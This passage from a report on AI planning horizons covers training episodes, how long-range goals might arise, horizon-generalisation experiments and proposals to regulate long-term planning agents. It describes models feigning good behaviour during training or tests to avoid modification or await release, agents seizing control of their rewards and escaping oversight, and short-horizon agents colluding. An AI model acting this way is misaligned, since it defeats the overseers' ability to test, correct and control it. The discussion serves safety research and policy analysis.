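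Holtman's planner has no such reason, because its simulated world contains no learned model of its own later decisions. It assumes it will stick to its current plan, so it would postpone forever and never try to bind itself. A language model that can read records of its earlier work might well detect that it keeps postponing.

In practice the problem may be rare. Lattimore and Hutter point out that many game programs use a moving window, because they search to a fixed depth, but seldom behave this badly, presumably because few games keep rewarding delay. They also proved that the loss is small when the weights change little from step to step, so it is fairly safe to cut off an exponentially discounted sum far enough ahead.

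### Two meanings of "episode"

Both BoMAI and Holtman's planner calculate which actions best serve a stated objective. A trained network may instead have another goal that happens to score well on that objective.

Carlsmith separates two things that people call an episode. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which training punishes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January to June, nothing in July can affect the training, so the incentivized episode lasts six months at most and usually much less. The intuitive episode is a natural unit that developers call an episode, such as a chess game or a conversation.

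The period a designer treats as an episode can differ from the incentivized episode, the period over which training rewards the model for planning. Language-model training scores each predicted token separately, but it also adjusts the network's activity at early tokens to help predict later ones. Anyone who treated one token as an episode would wrongly conclude that training never rewards preparation. Outer loops of selection can also lengthen the incentivized episode. BoMAI's door is a way of making sure that the two periods are the same.

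Carlsmith's incentivized episode includes only consequences that happen before the training update. Rewarding a model based on an overseer's forecast, as MONA does with approval, can therefore push the model towards results a year away even if the episode lasts a single step.

### Would training produce goals that outlast it?

The basic argument against expecting a model to develop goals that outlast the episode is that training puts no direct pressure on it to have them, and penalises them whenever they lead it to give up reward within the episode. Carlsmith notes that this applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a month. The exception is a model that gets high reward during training so that it can pursue its own goal later.

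Many long-range goals, however, don't lower a model's score during training. Suppose a model has ten minutes to collect gold coins. "Collect as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "collect as many coins as possible, ever" may lead to the same score. Even a goal that scored slightly worse might survive, because training doesn't remove every inefficiency. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which never selected anyone for results a trillion years away, although some people now care about them. The comparison shows that such goals can arise, but one example is weak evidence of how likely they are in a network.

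Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make these goals somewhat more likely, because they teach a model to think about later consequences and predict them well. Using short episodes to train for distant results is also risky, because an overseer may be able to judge that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm along the way. Training would then reward harmful and harmless versions of the goal equally.

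Writers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, have suggested several more specific routes to long-range goals. The evidence for them is uneven:

- **Imitation.** A model that has learned to write like far-sighted people may adopt their goals along with their style. The finance-minister prompts that made two models' answers about money more patient are some evidence for part of this, but a role may last only as long as the prompt that sets it.
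- **Simplicity.** A goal with no end date may be simpler for a network to represent than one with a deadline. This still appears to rest on argument alone. A network trained in ten-minute sessions might also have no explicit goal, just habits that work within ten minutes.
- **Trade between copies.** A model that cares only about today might leave something for tomorrow's copy, reasoning that yesterday's copy must have done the same for it. Kimi K2.6 reasoned in a similar way about a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma experiment.
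- **Playing along.** The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that training could favour long-range goals directly. Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting stamps but wants only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up other stamps and scores badly. If it also cares about next year, it may collect every colour for now, to avoid being changed, and score better. This assumes a model that understands its own training, and that training finds it easier to lengthen the model's goal than to correct it.

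Of these, only trade between copies has been tested in a training experiment, and the training made that behaviour rarer. The evidence for outer loops is stronger, but it comes only from very simple agents.

### Reaching goals farther away than any in training

Agents can work over longer distances than their training covered. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies agents that learn to reach a given place. An agent shows horizon generalisation if learning to reach nearby places makes it better at reaching distant ones.

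They use a doubling argument to prove that this is possible. Suppose a robot always moves correctly towards any place within 10 metres, and sets off for a place 20 metres away exactly as it would for the halfway point. It then moves correctly towards places 20 metres away too, and by the same argument 40 metres away, and so on. This works if the robot estimates distances in a way that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the best route. The robot must also have mastered short trips everywhere in the area, because the proof doesn't cover unfamiliar places.

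Myers and colleagues then trained simulated robots on goals up to 10 metres away and measured how much of their success rate remained when the distance doubled. One network had the triangle inequality built in and the other did not:

| Distance doubles | Four-legged robot in a maze, built in | Same robot, not built in | Humanoid robot, built in | Same robot, not built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
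| 15 to 30 m | 93% | 10% | 69% | 60% |
| 25 to 50 m | 25% | 0% | 24% | 16% |

The design of the network can therefore matter a lot. In the maze, two agents trained with the same distance limit differed greatly in how far beyond it they could go. Myers and colleagues calculate that an agent's total reach would be infinite if it kept at least half its success each time the distance doubled. These robots kept less than half at the longest distances, so their reach is probably finite.

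### Short and long training for language-model agents

The jump in length was larger in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model from the Qwen3.6 family on generated planning problems such as managing stock and choosing delivery routes. Training episodes averaged about 60 turns. The model then ran a simulated online business for 365 days, which took 1,147 to 1,825 turns, or 19 to 31 times as many.

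The trained model completed all five runs, with an average final balance of 182,844. The original model completed four of its five runs, went bankrupt in the other, and averaged 54,294. The original could therefore already keep going for a year, and the training apparently taught it to manage better. In one seven-period budgeting problem, the original model spent 27 of its 29 units in the first three periods and scored 0, while the trained model planned across all seven periods and got full marks.

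Training on shorter excerpts can still make an agent less capable. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* compared models trained to copy only the first part of an expert's work on a computer, with cut-offs from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Each model attempted every test task eight times. Successful attempts rose from 78 with the shortest cut-off to 111 at 12,000 tokens, then levelled off at 110. Models trained on short excerpts tended to stop too early. Successful runs took more rounds at 16,000 tokens than at 12,000, which suggests that models trained with the longer cut-off worked longer than necessary. Training on the short excerpts first and then on a selected half of the long ones raised successes to 122.

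The best horizon length also depends on the task. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), longer fixed horizons in reinforcement learning helped agents with complex tasks across several apps, but made training unstable on a benchmark for calling software functions.

A developer therefore cannot assume that an agent trained on hour-long tasks will be useless on week-long ones. But the researchers told the robot where to go and set the business agent's time frame at a year. The agents got better at reaching these distant goals, which does not show that their own goals became longer-term.

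A test of the goal horizon would look at how an agent acts when the only benefit of an action would come after the episode ends. On day 365, the business agent could spend money on stock that it could sell only after the run ended. If it knew that only the final balance counted, an agent with no goal beyond the run would keep the cash. An agent that regularly bought the stock might care about day 366, or might just be restocking out of habit. Changing only the stock's value after the run would help distinguish these explanations, as with the robot that chose between delivering and charging.

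### What short training still removes

Training on short episodes cannot guarantee short-term goals, but it removes one reason for a model to develop long-term ones. In Carlsmith's example, a model that wants only reward within a month-long episode has an incentive to join a scheme to seize control of its rewards if the scheme pays off within the month, and training could reinforce each step. With five-minute episodes, training would not reward the early steps unless they also helped within five minutes, so a long-term goal could arise only in a less direct way.

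Carlsmith also argues that short-sighted systems could do much of the work that seems to need long-range goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI that pursues only the reward for its next suggestion could help, as long as the person can recognise a good next step, as an overseer must under MONA. Carlsmith thinks that much AI safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, could work this way.

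Carlsmith accepts several objections to this. For some tasks, nobody may be able to judge the steps. Developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term. A powerful short-sighted planner might also be easy to turn into a far-sighted agent, for instance by putting it inside a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards a distant goal.

Developers also want models to consider the distant future in some ways. A company that trains a chatbot on single conversations still wants it to refuse to help build a bomb that will go off in ten years. A model that ignored everything after the conversation would have no reason of its own to refuse, so the company would have to train it specifically to refuse such requests.

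Competition may be the hardest objection to answer. Carlsmith thinks people may well train AI systems to have long-term goals even if safer methods would work. Researchers are already working on agents for much longer tasks, including what *KLong* (2026) calls "extremely long-horizon tasks". A developer that kept to short episodes would risk falling behind unless its competitors faced the same limit.

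## A proposed legal limit on long-term planning agents, and what an inspector could check

A law could put every competitor under the same limit. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and control the resources needed to build them. The lead author, Michael Cohen, also led the work on BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room.

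### Which agents the proposal would forbid

The proposal defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. It doesn't specify a minimum length for a "long" horizon. The main current examples are reinforcement learning agents trained for distant rewards. BoMAI would presumably fall outside the definition because it ranks plans only by the reward they bring within one episode.

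The ban would cover only long-term planning agents capable of escaping human control and taking over infrastructure. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen suggested listing the capabilities that would make this possible and estimating the computing power and training needed to produce them. Developers could still build long-term planners whose estimated capabilities fall below that level. Cohen would also exempt pure imitators of people, arguing that they won't attempt radically superhuman things however well they imitate.

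The case for singling out long-term planning agents rests on their incentives. If people can withhold an agent's reward, the agent gains by removing their ability to do so. Once it controls its own reward, something might still interrupt it, and it can always lower that risk a little by using more energy and resources. An agent that values rewards years from now has much more to gain from securing them than one whose last reward arrives within hours. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, add that a plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and slow, so an agent would need long-term planning to carry it out.

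### Why passing a test would not be enough

Regulators usually let a company sell a dangerous product once it passes a safety test. Cohen and colleagues think this can't work for long-term planning agents, because a test of whether an agent would escape has to offer it a chance to escape. If the chance is real, the agent may escape. If it is fake and the agent notices, the agent has a reason to behave well until its developer releases it. In the interview, Cohen predicted that fake chances could work for years, and fill hundreds of papers, on agents that don't recognise them, and then fail on the first agent that does.

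Cohen and colleagues combine mandatory reporting with controls on production, presumably so that a regulator learns of a project before the agent exists. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could verify that an advanced planner was safe.

### Counting actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a limit that is easier to count: the number of actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. Osogami doubts that limits on computing power will be enough, because agents increasingly plan by computing while they run. That computation is hard to add up because an agent can save the result of one search and reuse it in another run, or retrain itself to do in one step what used to take a long search.

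The limit would rise one action at a time. Agents could take T actions once there is good evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Raising the limit to T + 1 would then require equally good evidence from experience with T actions. The count could include only actions with outside effects, such as calling another program, and not the tokens of an agent's reasoning. Developers would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the limit and how they count it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

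That evidence would always be limited, because ten possible actions at each step give 10²⁰ sequences of length 20, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. Risk could also rise suddenly, just as the look-ahead needed in the game Kangaroo jumped when the episode became slightly longer.

A cap on actions doesn't limit the planning horizon either. An agent allowed five actions could use one to schedule a program to run next year, and an agent that renames a million files needs a million actions but no foresight. The cap does guarantee that a person looks at the work at regular intervals. Osogami admits that the cap would intentionally slow the growth of agents' autonomy.

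### Writing the horizon down

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose that developers document how far ahead their systems plan, instead of limiting it. They point out that the designer of a reinforcement learning system chooses this horizon, often without precedent, and that making it too short or too long can do harm. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. One that plans too far ahead may learn to crawl along to save fuel or prepare for a busy junction miles away, enraging the drivers behind it.

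In a Reward Report, the developer would record such choices and the reasons for them, and revise the report after seeing how the system behaves in use. Regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups could then examine the choices and challenge them, in court if necessary.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes legal limits on properties measured by probes inside the network, including how persistently an agent pursues a goal. A control program would adjust the network's activity until the probe showed a permitted level. Boddy and Joseph haven't tested this. Persistence also differs from planning horizon, since an agent might try forty ways to fix a bug within ten minutes without planning for anything after that. The control program would guarantee only the probe's reading, so an inspector would need to test the agent's behaviour separately.

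### What existing rules use

No law or code in force in December 2026 appears to limit planning horizon or use it to decide which AI systems to restrict. The European Union's AI Act mainly uses computing power to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", which bring those duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold but doesn't measure how far ahead the model plans.

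Two European texts come closer. *Annex XI* (2024) to the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their key design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". A discount factor or an episode length could well count as such a choice, but the annex mentions neither. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the Act, lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that developers should consider as possible sources of risk, but it sets no maximum planning horizon.

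### What an inspector could check

An inspector with full access could examine four things:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor and episode length | How far ahead training counted rewards | How far ahead the trained model looks, and what it wants |
| Memory kept between sessions | Whether a plan can carry on from one session to the next | Whether the agent has aims beyond its assigned task |
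| Records of which versions the developer kept | The longest period over which results decided what survived | Whether this selection was strong enough to matter |
| Tests on the finished model | That the agent acts for later benefits, if it is seen to do so | That it never would, if it isn't |

The inspector would need to convert the training settings into clock time. At γ = 0.99 and 20 seconds a step, for example, the effective horizon is about 33 minutes. The inspector would also have to find out whether any rewards were forecasts of later usefulness, as in MONA, because episode length would then understate how far into the future the rewards accounted for. To catch false records, the inspector could restart training from a saved checkpoint with the stated settings and check whether the result resembles the next checkpoint.

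A program that plans by explicit search, such as Holtman's planner, has a setting in its code for how many steps it looks ahead. A language model has no such setting, so its memory is more important to an inspector. Memory includes notes, databases, scheduled jobs and messages to other agents. An inspector can read most of these, and can also delete or change an entry to see whether the agent's next actions change.

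An inspector can easily miss selection among versions of an agent because it happens outside training. In the experiments with population-based training, selection favoured far-sighted versions. To check whether a developer's selection did the same, an inspector needs records of which versions were discarded and why. The developer may not keep those records unless a law requires it.

An agent that gives up reward now for a benefit after its episode has provided important evidence that it plans beyond the episode. Cohen's argument about testing weakens only the opposite result, because a capable agent that doesn't make this trade may have recognised the test.

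### A coding agent that runs for three weeks

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on tasks that take it about an hour and at most 100 actions. The company sets γ = 1 and gives one reward at the end of each task, for passing a set of tests. A customer then uses the agent to move a large database. Every hour, the customer's software restarts the agent with an empty working text, gives it the notes from earlier sessions and tells it to continue. Over three weeks of continuous running, the agent goes through 504 sessions and takes up to 50,400 actions.

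The training records would correctly show a horizon of one hour, but the notes would contain a three-week plan. The training horizon does not limit what the agent can do. For example, the model that ran a simulated business for a year had been trained on much shorter episodes.

Whether this system is a long-term planning agent depends on what the inspector counts as the algorithm. The company designed the model for one-hour tasks, but the customer designed the combination of model, notes and restarts to reach a goal three weeks away. How much of this ability lies in the model and how much in the software around it is an unsolved problem, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. An inspector could get a partial answer by running the same model without notes, and a different model with the same notes and restarts.

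Under Osogami's scheme, a limit of 100 actions would require someone to approve the work 24 times a day. A limit of 2,400 would require approval only once a day, but the company would first have to show that sequences of up to 2,399 actions were safe. The company would need to revise a Reward Report as soon as it learned that customers were running the agent for weeks.

None of this shows whether the agent plans for anything after the move is finished. To test that, the inspector could let it find an administrator's password in its last session, when it no longer needs one. In half the trials, the instructions would mention that the customer erases all notes when the project ends. If the agent saves the password much less often in those trials, it was probably saving it for later use in the other trials. If it saves the password equally often in both halves, habit is a better explanation.

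### Objections and replies

Language models don't fit the definition well. In the interview, Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitate human text. Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning for coding and mathematics, so an exemption for imitators would cover less of what they sell. The word "designed" is also a problem, because a network that learned a distant goal by accident would arguably fall outside the definition, though it could be just as dangerous as one built for that goal.

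One reply is to base the law on how developers train a model rather than on its goals. The law would cover any model that received rewards for long tasks, which inspectors can check in training records. It would also cover harmless systems. Cohen accepts this and hopes that research will narrow the category, but argues that governments can't wait for that research. This argument is more convincing if one thinks an AI takeover is likely.

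Long tasks also account for much of the money to be made from agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that much research aims to lengthen planning horizons, and Cohen concedes that BoMAI's sealed room would be inconvenient for some uses. The proposal would not restrict less capable agents, and no company would lose customers to a domestic rival that ignored the limit. For foreign rivals, Cohen suggests treaties with verification, or restrictions on their access to the necessary hardware. If a ban is politically impossible, Cohen would start with export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests. These replies help less as agents improve, because the most capable agents are probably also the most profitable, and a ban based on capability would reach them first.

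A developer could also get around a limit by chaining short-horizon systems. Ten agents with 100 actions each can carry out a plan of 1,000 actions while each stays within its own limit. Osogami proposes counting the actions of cooperating agents together, as one connected graph. A central controller could keep that count, and agents without a controller would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that specialised agents with complementary skills could also collude if they wanted to preserve themselves.

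A deliberate chain is easier to inspect than a single far-sighted network in one respect, because its parts have to pass instructions to each other, usually as text that a person can read. But an inspector who examined each agent separately would find that all ten had short horizons. The rule would therefore have to cover whatever assigns the subtasks, whether that is another model, an ordinary program or a member of staff.
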